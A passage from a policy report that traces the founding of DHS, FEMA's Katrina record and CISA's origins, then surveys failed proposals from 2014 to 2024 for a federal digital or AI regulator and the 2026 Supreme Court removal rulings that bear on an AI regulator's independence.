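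Lieberman's committee approved an expanded version of his bill on May 22, 2002, by 7 votes to 3. Most of the Republicans voted against it because the White House opposed it, according to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record. But four of Bush's senior officials, including Ridge and Daniels, had been secretly drafting their own plan since April 23. Bush announced the plan on June 6. It covered nearly 170,000 employees, compared with about 119,500 under Lieberman's bill.

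The attacks do not fully explain Bush's change of mind, since he had resisted a department for months after them. By June, Ridge's office was struggling and Congress might have created a department without the president. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast 2006) argues that he partly wanted to avoid losing a major legislative battle.

### The bill and the midterm campaign

House leaders of both parties agreed on a fast procedure that gave twelve standing committees about three weeks to suggest changes to Bush's bill. A temporary select committee under Dick Armey, the majority leader, then wrote the version for the floor and could ignore their advice. Several committees tried to keep agencies they oversaw out of the department. The Transportation Committee, for example, wanted FEMA and the Coast Guard left where they were. Armey's committee overruled most of these requests, and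 the House passed the bill on July 26 by 295 votes to 132. Like Lyndon Johnson's space committee in 1958, the select committee got a bill past members who were protecting their committees' jurisdiction, but it did not take over that jurisdiction as Johnson's had.

The Senate moved more slowly because of a dispute over the rules for the department's workers. Bush wanted the secretary to be able to write new rules for hiring, pay and discipline, and wanted the power to exempt parts of the department from union bargaining. Lieberman's bill kept the existing civil service protections and bargaining rights. The two sides' bills now covered largely the same agencies, but five attempts to end debate had failed by October 1, and Congress adjourned for the midterm elections without a law.

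Republicans used the delay in the campaign. In Georgia they attacked Max Cleland, a Democratic senator who had lost three limbs in Vietnam, for voting against Bush's version. Cleland lost his seat, and Republicans won control of the Senate. A week after the election, three moderate senators made a deal with the White House, according to PBS NewsHour's *House Passes Homeland Security Bill* (2002). The Senate passed the final bill 90 to 9 on November 19, and Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25.

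Bush got most of the flexibility he had demanded, but in 2005 a federal judge blocked much of the department's new labor system, and officials eventually abandoned it.

### What went in and what stayed out

The act merged 22 bodies. The table shows some of them, with duties that had little to do with terrorism.

| Body | Previous home | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | Transportation | Marine safety, fisheries, oil spills |
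| Customs Service | Treasury | Collecting duties, stopping drugs |
| Secret Service | Treasury | Investigating counterfeit money |
| FEMA | Independent | Floods, hurricanes and other disasters |
| Plum Island Animal Disease Center | Agriculture | Research on livestock diseases |

Neither Bush's plan nor the main bills in Congress used a definition of homeland security to decide what belonged in the department. Senator Robert Byrd proposed to define the term and choose the department's components in stages, but the Senate rejected his amendment by 70 votes to 28. The drafters moved whole agencies partly because separating their unrelated programs might have cost more, and partly because they wanted to pass a law before Congress adjourned.

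The new department did not include the FBI or the CIA, whose failure to share information became a central subject of later inquiries. On the day Bush announced his plan, the FBI agent Coleen Rowley told a Senate committee how FBI headquarters had mishandled a warning before the attacks. The plan took only two small units from the FBI, with 810 employees in total. The administration argued that the FBI investigated many crimes besides terrorism and that the CIA had to serve the president directly, so the department would receive their reports without controlling the agencies. Moving the FBI and the CIA would also have meant a fight with the Justice Department and the intelligence committees.

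In 2002, a Cato Institute witness objected that Bush had proposed a solution before Congress had finished investigating the problem. Congress created the 9/11 Commission two days after Bush signed the Homeland Security Act, and in 2004 it passed a separate law reorganizing the intelligence agencies on the commission's advice. Some now cite the commission as a model for an inquiry into AI. After an attack, lawmakers can face pressure to reorganize before anyone has established what went wrong, and they then tend to move the agencies that are easiest to move.

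### Did the merger have another purpose?

*Crisis Bureaucracy* also argues that Bush's plan was much larger than any earlier proposal because he wanted to change what the absorbed agencies did. If a president gives an agency new security duties but no more money, it has to take resources from the work it did before the merger, which officials call its legacy mandate. A president can weaken environmental or safety regulation this way without asking Congress to repeal a law.

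Cohen and colleagues give three main reasons for suspecting this. The administration pressed for the largest possible department although some of its aides saw risks to security. Legislators and agency employees understood at the time that the merger threatened the older duties. Bush promised that the department would need no additional revenue, and his aides even considered including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Cohen and colleagues admit that they cannot show how far Bush consciously planned the result.

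The Coast Guard offers some evidence that the new department drew resources away from missions other than homeland security. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007) reports that the hours its boats and aircraft spent on environmental protection fell 64 percent from pre-attack levels, and those spent on marine safety fell 43 percent. But the Coast Guard reported these declines as it was joining the department, so the attacks themselves must have caused much of the change. Cuéllar also cites department figures showing that the share of resources for missions other than homeland security fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006. That comparison depends on how officials classified the work, and *The Two Faces of DHS* notes that the government had no authorized definition for separating homeland security from other missions.

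### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina tested the merger in August 2005. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands went without basic essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). FEMA had lost some of its most important work since joining DHS. GAO's *Budget Issues* (2007) lists 11 preparedness functions that moved from FEMA to other parts of DHS between November 2002 and September 2005.

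In April 2005, before Hurricane Katrina, the president of the national association of emergency managers told a House subcommittee that "we will fail the way we are going." Michael Brown, FEMA's director, opposed moving its preparedness work and complained that DHS had cut its basic operating budget by 14.8 percent. Brown resigned after the storm and had reason to blame the department, but he had identified several of the weaknesses in March 2005. Officials had also refused New Orleans's request to spend a federal security grant on cheap aluminum boats for flood rescues. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of a House select committee, describes these warnings and a loss of experienced staff.

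The same report also contains contrary evidence. Parts of FEMA's response were larger than anything it had done before, and Hurricane Katrina might have overwhelmed FEMA even before it joined DHS. Government auditors found that 30 of the 36 main capabilities DHS wanted local responders to have would help in both terrorist attacks and natural disasters. The Coast Guard, which had also joined DHS, rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans.

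FEMA's money is also hard to trace. Between fiscal 2003 and 2005, programs worth more than $1.3 billion moved into the agency and programs worth nearly $1.5 billion moved out, while its staff stayed about the same size. The GAO could not determine how these transfers affected daily operations because FEMA's records were too poor.

FEMA's experience supports the claim about the merger's effects better than the claim about Bush's motives. The merger pushed aside one of FEMA's older duties, but Bush had proposed putting all terrorism preparedness inside FEMA, which would have enlarged it. Congress instead divided that work to keep part of it close to law enforcement, and two secretaries of homeland security later took more responsibilities away from FEMA. The Coast Guard was better protected because the act gave it independent status within the department and limited changes to its missions.

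After Katrina, the Senate committee recommended abolishing FEMA and building a stronger agency inside DHS. In 2006 Congress kept FEMA, returned many of its preparedness functions and limited the secretary's power to remove them. Secretaries have still used FEMA staff for other work. House Transportation Committee Democrats report that FEMA has helped process detained immigrants and recruit immigration officers, and that it has lost more than 5,000 full-time employees since January 2025. Their report is partisan, but FEMA confirmed the immigration work in writing to the GAO.

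### The costs of consolidation

Congress merged its military committees in 1946, a year before it created what became the Defense Department. It did not make a similar change before creating DHS, although the Brookings Institution urged it in July 2002 to rethink its committee arrangements. Dozens of committees kept jurisdiction over DHS. One possible benefit of this divided jurisdiction is that individual members lost influence over disaster money. *The Political Economy of FEMA* found that, between FEMA's merger into DHS and Hurricane Katrina, states with members on FEMA's oversight committees no longer received more disaster spending than others.

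In January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved, the GAO put the new department on its high-risk list, which covers the federal programs most vulnerable to waste and mismanagement or most in need of reform. The GAO narrowed the entry as management improved, but the department's financial and computer systems were still on the list in 2025.

Putting so many services in one department also means that a dispute over one can disrupt the others. In January 2026 Democrats sought limits on immigration enforcement after federal agents killed two protesters, and agreed to fund DHS only temporarily. When that funding later lapsed, airport screeners and members of the Coast Guard missed paychecks, and FEMA slowed its recovery work, according to The Cipher Brief. The final agreement funded most of the department through September but left out immigration enforcement.

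### CISA, the quiet agency

In November 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with almost none of this conflict. It turned an existing DHS office, the National Protection and Programs Directorate, into an agency with its own director. Officials had complained that companies couldn't tell from the old name that the office worked on cybersecurity. No single attack forced the change, and the bill passed without a recorded vote in either house. No other department lost staff or powers, and no committee lost jurisdiction.

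*Paths to an AI Agency*, Kelly's student project comparing the origins of several agencies, finds that small agencies are easier to create than large ones and tend to have clearer mandates. CISA and DHS fit that pattern, though CISA was easy to create partly because Congress gave it little new authority. CISA mainly advises companies and helps protect civilian government networks.

CISA's regulatory powers have been less secure. Congress let its authority over security at chemical plants expire in July 2023. A 2022 law told CISA to require companies in critical industries to report serious cyberattacks, but the reporting requirement depends on a rule that the agency was still finalizing in September 2026 (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

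Cutting CISA's staff proved easier than repealing its statute would have been. President Trump dismissed the agency's first director, Chris Krebs, in 2020 for vouching for the security of the election Trump lost. In April 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people. The White House was still accusing the agency of suppressing conservative views at the time. CISA lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) describes House Democrats' request that the GAO study the damage.

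The administration has since begun to rebuild CISA. In June 2026 the secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, promised to refill about 600 jobs, and by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, as director. By then the agency had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*).

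## Proposals for a digital technology regulator, 2014 to 2024

Congress set up CISA in 2018 mainly to advise companies on protecting their networks. Congress has not created an agency to regulate what technology companies do with personal data, online platforms or AI, although law professors, former officials and members of both parties proposed one repeatedly between 2014 and 2024. The proposals dealt first with robots and algorithms, then with privacy and the power of large platforms, and finally with AI models that could help someone build a weapon. None of the bills received a committee vote.

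### Robots and algorithms

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a small advisory body in *The case for a federal robotics commission*, published by Brookings in 2014. His main example was Toyota drivers' reports that their cars accelerated on their own. The federal highway safety agency lacked the experts to tell whether software was the cause, so it turned to NASA, whose engineers reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic cause. Calo argued that regulators could not keep borrowing engineers from NASA. He also cited the Federal Communications Commission, which had spent ten years studying radios that choose their own frequencies and was still taking comments on them.

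Calo's proposed Federal Robotics Commission would have had a handful of engineers working with experts in law and policy. It would have funded research, advised other agencies and filed court briefs, but not written rules. Calo thought it "deeply inadvisable" to give such a body enforcement powers so early. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* argued that it was unlikely to stay advisory. Calo's own paper gave some support to this view, since he hoped for "the kernel of an agency" that could eventually regulate robotics.

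In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that could certify AI systems but not ban them. A company could choose to submit its source code and test results to the agency for a safety certificate. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence. If an uncertified system did, the companies that had built, sold or operated it would be liable even if they had not been negligent, and the victim could collect the full damages from any of them.

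Scherer also argued that any AI regulator would have difficulty supplying expertise, which is part of an agency's purpose. When a technology is new, the few people who understand it can command high pay in industry. AI research had also changed direction several times, so experts on current systems might struggle to judge later ones.

Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed a stronger regulator in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The agency would sort algorithms by how hard they were to predict and explain. It would leave most of them alone but could require premarket approval for the most dangerous. A company might have to show with 95 percent confidence that its self-driving car would have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on the 2012 death rate. The agency could also approve the software for highways only. Tutt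 preferred one regulator to several because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and two agencies could treat it differently.

Tutt recounted the elixir and thalidomide disasters and urged Congress to act before an algorithm caused a similar crisis. In his account, Congress had strengthened the FDA only after drugs had killed or injured people, which suggests it was unlikely to act early on algorithms.

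### Cambridge Analytica and the privacy bills

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. A researcher's personality quiz had collected information about the people who took it and about their Facebook friends, who had not agreed to take part. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. In April, committees of both houses questioned its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

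The Cambridge Analytica scandal was a sudden, highly visible focusing event, but it led to neither a new agency nor a general privacy law. Nobody could say exactly who had suffered or how. Most users had no way to know what the firm had done with their data, and nobody could show that it had changed their votes. The 2017 theft of about 147 million Americans' records from the credit bureau Equifax had also affected many people but produced few identifiable victims.

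Diffuse harm is an incomplete explanation, because household accidents were just as scattered and Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission to reduce them. A study commission had already estimated the total number of injuries and drafted a bill, but Congress set up no such commission on privacy.

Facebook also already had a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had put the company under a privacy order in 2012. In July 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for violating that order. Many critics thought the settlement was too lenient, but it allowed lawmakers to treat the scandal as a matter for an existing agency.

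In November 2019 Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, House Democrats from Silicon Valley, introduced the Online Privacy Act. It would have let people see, correct and delete the data companies held about them, and barred companies from selling it without explicit consent. A new Digital Privacy Agency would have written the detailed rules. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley Democrats push tough new online privacy law* reported that the agency would have 1,600 employees and could fine companies up to $42,530 for each violation, the same maximum as the FTC. A single director would have run the agency for a five-year term, according to Wyrich's *These congresswomen want a new federal agency to start protecting online privacy*.

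The Online Privacy Act of 2019 died in committee (LegiScan, 2019). Its sponsors, Eshoo and Lofgren, tried again two years later. Their *Summary of the Online Privacy Act* (2021) called Cambridge Analytica and the Equifax breach "but two symptoms of a much larger problem."

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed a Data Protection Agency in February 2020. In *Confronting A Data Privacy Crisis, Gillibrand Announces Landmark Legislation* (2020), her office accused the FTC of failing to enforce its own orders and ignoring dozens of detailed complaints. The new agency would have taken over the FTC's privacy powers, according to Inside Privacy's *Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand Proposes New Digital Privacy Agency*. Unlike the House bill, Gillibrand's did not contain a general privacy law, so the agency would have relied heavily on existing statutes.

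Gillibrand's bill had no cosponsors and also died in committee (LegiScan, *US SB3300*, 2020). She introduced a new version in June 2021 (BigDATAwire, 2021), but it also failed.

### Regulating the platforms

Others wanted a regulator that covered more than privacy. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, called in 2019 for a law on digital platforms and an agency to administer it. In August 2020 three former officials published a fuller plan. They were Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Phil Verveer, who had been a lawyer there, and Gene Kimmelman, who had worked on antitrust at the Justice Department. All three were Democrats, according to Axios' *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* (2020).

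*New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions*, a 2020 paper from the Shorenstein Center, argued that antitrust law was too slow to control digital platforms and too narrow to do much about privacy or misinformation. The government's dispute with Microsoft began with an FTC investigation in 1990 and ended in 2004. Four years later, Google released its Chrome browser, which soon overtook both Microsoft's browser and the rivals that the case had aimed to protect.

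The Digital Platform Agency they proposed would have enforced two old common-law principles. A duty of care would have required companies to guard against harm their services might do, and a duty to deal would have required them to give others access to essential services. The agency would have worked with companies on enforceable codes of conduct, but could have acted alone if that failed. This would have given it more leverage over slow or unhelpful companies than the Consumer Product Safety Commission had over the outsiders who drafted its standards in the 1970s.

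The Atlantic Council's *Why a well-intended 'Digital Platform Agency' may not fit* (2020) questioned whether a national agency suited a global network. Wheeler and his coauthors saw the network's global reach as a reason to create one, writing that without American rules, American companies would have to follow those of other governments.

In May 2022, Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado included many of these ideas in a bill to create a five-member Digital Platform Commission. The commission could have imposed stricter rules on the most important platforms, including audits of their algorithms. Outside experts would have sat on a council that proposed codes of conduct. Bennet reintroduced the bill in May 2023 with another Democrat, Peter Welch of Vermont, and made clear that it covered AI.

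In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, proposed a Digital Consumer Protection Commission. The largest platforms would have needed a federal license, which the commission could revoke for repeated and serious lawbreaking. As a law professor, Warren had proposed what became the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis.

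### Licenses for AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On May 16, 2023, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw the license from a company that broke safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, also supported a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies.

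The senators welcomed Altman warmly. Two critics writing for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization, noted that Senator Dick Durbin called it "historic" for companies to come in and ask for regulation. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, was more cautious, warning that companies would outmaneuver a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

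In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent body would license and audit companies that developed powerful general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk ways, such as facial recognition. People harmed by AI could sue. The framework did not cover the body's structure or the funding it would need, and the two senators had not turned it into a licensing bill by the end of 2024.

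### An office in the Commerce Department

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and a bipartisan group of senators took a narrower approach. Their April 2024 framework addressed the danger that AI could help someone make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. It listed several possible overseers, including a new agency, a coordinating body and the Commerce or Energy Department. By December the group had chosen Commerce. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate.

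The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if they had broad abilities or were designed for sensitive fields such as biology. Before releasing one, a company would have had to run tests designed by the office, report the results and notify the office. The office would then have had up to 90 days to review the model, and could have prohibited its release if the company had not done enough to reduce the risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

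The bill would have banned the release of a model only after the office had prohibited it, so in this respect it was closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 one. It did not expressly require a company to wait for the review to finish, though the Secretary of Commerce could have set deadlines by regulation. It also covered only access outside the company, so a company could have used a dangerous model internally without a review.

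Burgan wrote in MeriTalk that the reviews would have resembled those of the committee that examines foreign investments for national security risks. Romney called the bill "a starting point for discussion."

The office would have been much smaller than the agencies in the earlier bills. Congress would have authorized $50 million for it, and its staff would have included at least one employee from each of eight other bodies, including the National Security Agency. Putting it inside the Commerce Department made the proposal cheaper and let its sponsors avoid a fight over a new commission. But the office would have had little independence. The president could have dismissed its head at will, and the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American industry, would have decided appeals. Three of the main bills of 2026 also placed oversight in the Commerce Department.

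### Would a digital regulator work?

Critics of a new agency argue that AI is too general a technology for a single regulator. The same methods can guide a car, approve a loan or write a song, and each use has different risks. The two Federalist Society writers accepted that some technical knowledge applies to all these uses, but argued that deciding how safe a car or a medical device must be takes other knowledge, which existing agencies have. In the critics' view, an agency with power over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator."

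The objection is strongest against a body with a broad mandate, such as the one Tutt proposed. Tutt answered that the agency could exempt most algorithms from the start. In *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* (Brookings, 2023), Wheeler also proposed fitting the rules to the risk, so that AI in online games would not face the same oversight as AI that affects national security. However, both would have let the agency decide how much to regulate, and an agency can widen its own reach over time.

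S. 5616 addressed the objection more directly by writing the limits into the statute. The office could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. This made its task manageable but excluded most of the problems that had prompted the earlier proposals, such as misuse of personal data and algorithmic discrimination.

Critics also fear regulatory capture. A regulator that oversees one industry depends on it for information and may come to share its dislike of disruption. Large companies can help write the first rules and can afford to comply with them, while a new competitor or an open-source developer may be unable to do either. Altman's proposal was open to this suspicion because OpenAI would have been among the first to get a license. Supporters of regulation have similar worries. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*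 warns of "check-box certification" that distracts officials from using their existing powers.

A high licensing threshold protects small companies unless they build a model large enough to need a license. Tutt responded to the danger of capture by arguing that leaving the work to others could be worse. Companies can influence state legislatures too, and he thought divided authority was more likely to lead to incoherence and inaction. But when agencies share responsibility, it may be harder for an industry to capture all of them.

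The best argument for a new body is that existing agencies lack technical staff. The Toyota case is good evidence of this, although it also shows that one agency can borrow experts from another. Tutt argued that a single agency could attract better people than ten agencies competing for them. S. 5616 would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service pay rules, which partly addressed Scherer's concern about salaries. But the office would also have borrowed staff from eight other bodies, an acknowledgment that much of the relevant knowledge was already in the government.

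Critics and supporters also disagree about speed. Companies may update their systems every week, so a formal review could be out of date before it was finished. In response, the Brookings article proposed codes of conduct, which officials and companies could revise more easily than ordinary rules, and noted that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914. Neither side had much evidence. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, but the companies took part voluntarily and the institute could not block a model.

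### Why none passed

Most bills in Congress never get a committee vote, so the failure of any one of these proposals proves little. The table shows what the five main bills would have created.

| Bill | Regulator | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Online Privacy Act, 2019 | Independent agency with one director | Democrats |
| Data Protection Act, 2020 | Independent agency with one director | One Democrat |
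| Digital Platform Commission Act, 2022 | Five-member commission | One Democrat |
| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, 2023 | Licensing commission | One Democrat, one Republican |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Office in the Commerce Department | Two Republicans, two Democrats, one independent |

The privacy bills became caught up in two older disputes. According to *Two Silicon Valley Congresswomen Propose a New Federal Agency* (Price, 2019), members could not agree on whether a federal privacy law should preempt state laws or on whether it should let individuals sue. Democrats generally wanted to keep strong state laws and allow lawsuits. Most Republicans and many companies wanted one national standard that only officials could enforce.

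These disputes also hindered a later bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, after its sponsors had compromised on both points. But Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken California's privacy law, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions too weak, and it never reached the House floor. The bill relied on the FTC, so the proposal for a new agency was not the only obstacle to a privacy law.

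The FTC's existence made a new agency harder to justify. Lawmakers who wanted stricter rules could have the FTC enforce them and avoid arguments about a new agency's design, staff and cost. A 2022 bill on algorithms, for example, would have added a Bureau of Technology to the FTC. The FTC also claimed authority over AI, and its chair, Lina Khan, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exception to the laws on the books." Gillibrand and her allies criticized the commission much more harshly than anyone had criticized the FDA in 1938, but they did not persuade Congress to replace it.

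Few of the sponsors controlled a committee that could advance their bills. McMahon, Monroney and Magnuson had each led the committee or subcommittee that worked on the legislation for their agencies, but Gillibrand, Bennet and Romney did not sit on the Senate Commerce Committee, which received their bills. Blumenthal and Hawley held their hearings in a Judiciary subcommittee. Eshoo and Lofgren each belonged to a committee with jurisdiction over their bill, but neither chaired hers.

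Companies lobbied against many of these ideas. Gillibrand's office said that technology companies spent millions of dollars a year opposing regulation. According to the Shorenstein Center paper, they persuaded policymakers that rules would stifle innovation and help China. Both accounts come from advocates, and neither shows that lobbying stopped a particular bill. A company can ask for a regulator in principle and still oppose a specific law. Altman called for a regulator in his 2023 testimony, but in August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on AI safety, partly because it wanted the federal government to set the rules.

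Many Republicans also distrusted new agencies. They particularly opposed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Tutt considered the best model for his agency. In 2011, 44 Republican senators refused to confirm any director for the bureau unless Congress replaced the post with a commission and made other changes. Anger at technology companies overcame this distrust for Graham and Hawley, but few Republicans followed them.

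The Republican Party's position hardened in 2024, when its platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. That November, Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Romney's group introduced S. 5616 on December 19. The bill expired when the new Congress met on January 3, 2025, the day Romney retired from the Senate.

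## Whether a new regulator can still be made independent

Several of the failed digital bills would have created a commission whose members served fixed terms, making them harder for a president to control. Congress can still create commissions, but it probably can no longer stop a president from dismissing their members at will. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which had been Congress's model for many later agencies. Congress has other ways to limit a president's influence over a regulator, but most of them also make the regulator slower.

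### The removal cases before 2025

The Constitution provides for impeaching officials but contains no rule on whether the president may dismiss them. In 1920 Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. The Supreme Court upheld the firing in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president who must see that the laws are carried out has to be able to remove the people who carry them out.

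Nine years later the Court made an exception. Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal on the FTC, so he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative Herbert Hoover appointee, without naming any fault. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the FTC filled in the details of statutes and judged cases, and so helped Congress and the courts without exercising any of the president's power. Within weeks the House added similar protection from removal to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and workers. Congress later gave it to the Atomic Energy Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

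The Court began to limit the exception in 2010. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the bureau, which regulates lenders, from removal at will. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court applied the same rule to the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency and held that it did not matter how much power an agency had. After that, Congress could protect the leaders of a regulatory agency only if the agency was run by a commission.

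### The dismissals of 2025

President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the NLRB in January 2025 without alleging any of the grounds the law requires for removal. Her departure left the board one member short of the quorum it needed to decide cases. Lower courts reinstated her, but in May the Supreme Court put their orders on hold. The majority thought the government would probably show that the NLRB exercised "considerable executive power." It also thought letting a dismissed official keep using that power would do more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed one out of office.

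The order in *Trump v. Wilcox* was temporary, but it soon affected the safety agencies. A federal judge reinstated the three CPSC commissioners Trump had dismissed in May. In July, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect because it saw no real difference between their case and Wilcox's. Trump had also dismissed Christopher Hanson from the NRC in June. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that he removed dozens of officials who were protected from removal without cause, and that members of at least eight agencies sued.

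The FTC case tested the 1935 ruling, *Humphrey's Executor*, most directly. In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Lower courts sided with Slaughter because the 1935 ruling concerned the same agency and statute. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether to overrule it.

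### What the Court decided in June 2026

Roberts wrote for six justices. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, and its drafters rejected a council partly so that people would know whom to blame. Roberts argued that because presidents cannot carry out the laws alone, they must be able to dismiss the officials who do it for them. He also relied on the First Congress, which in his view accepted in 1789 that the president had this power.

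The FTC writes binding rules, judges companies in its own proceedings and sues for penalties that have reached billions of dollars. Roberts counted all of this as executive power, which he said an agency exercises whenever it carries out a law against private parties, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." Almost any AI regulator would exercise executive power by that definition, because licensing a model or fining its developer applies a law to a private company.

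*Humphrey's Executor* now covers, at most, a body with no executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work, and cited an earlier ruling that counted investigating and informing as such work. Congress could therefore probably protect the members of a board that studied AI accidents and reported on them from at-will removal. The board would have no power to stop the release of a model, though its reports could embarrass a company or a president.

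The Court left other questions open, including the status of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. The most important one for AI concerns "inferior officers," who work under another official below the president. Older cases allowed Congress to protect some of them from being fired when a department head appoints them. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have called those cases into question. If those cases still hold, Congress might still be able to protect the director of a testing laboratory inside a department. But the president could fire the secretary above that director, and the secretary could overrule the laboratory unless the statute prevented it.

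Congress could also write for-cause removal protection into an AI statute and hope that the Court would make another exception. In earlier cases the Court has removed the invalid protection and left the rest of the statute in force, so Congress might give broad powers to a regulator under presidential control. It could guard against this with a clause ending some of the agency's powers if a court struck down the protection, but that would give any company that wanted a weaker regulator a strong reason to sue.

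### Gorsuch's worry and Sotomayor's

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about the ruling's consequences. He argued that Congress had given commissions wide power to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it thought presidents could not control them, and that presidents now could. A company out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but not several agencies acting together. An AI company that needed a federal license to release each model would be especially vulnerable.

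Gorsuch doubted that Congress could easily take these powers back, since a president could veto the bill. He wanted courts to enforce limits on how much lawmaking power Congress may delegate, and to require clear authorization from Congress before an agency uses an extraordinary power. No other justice joined his opinion, and in 2025 the Court had upheld a telephone subsidy program against a similar argument, with Gorsuch dissenting. Even so, a statute that only told a regulator to keep AI "safe" would invite a legal challenge.

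Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented for three justices. She wrote that Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887 and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted them. She named the NRC and the CPSC among the agencies likely to come under full presidential control. She also argued that a commission's other safeguards would now be weaker. A president can fire every member of the opposing party, cut short a fixed term, or keep dismissing members until only the chair remains. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

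### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court ruled 5 to 4 that Lisa Cook could stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while she contested her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025, alleging that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before taking office. The majority in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) held that the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it, and that a social media post demanding her resignation was not enough.

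The government had not challenged the Federal Reserve's removal protection, but the Court upheld it anyway. Roberts compared the Federal Reserve to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Presidents controlled neither bank, and appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton had warned that people would lose confidence in a bank if they even suspected politicians of manipulating it. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the early banks had not regulated other banks or officially set monetary policy, which weakens the comparison.

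An AI regulator would have trouble claiming the same exception, because the majority relied on history as well as on the need for independence, and such a regulator has no obvious eighteenth-century counterpart. Supporters could argue that safety decisions, like interest rates, suffer when politicians want quick results, and Sotomayor asked why that reasoning should apply only to monetary policy. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for historical counterparts in future cases, and it describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception for now.

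Congress probably could not keep AI regulation independent by giving it to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, the majority declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, asked whether history might support other exceptions and noted that the Court had not said.

### What Congress can still use

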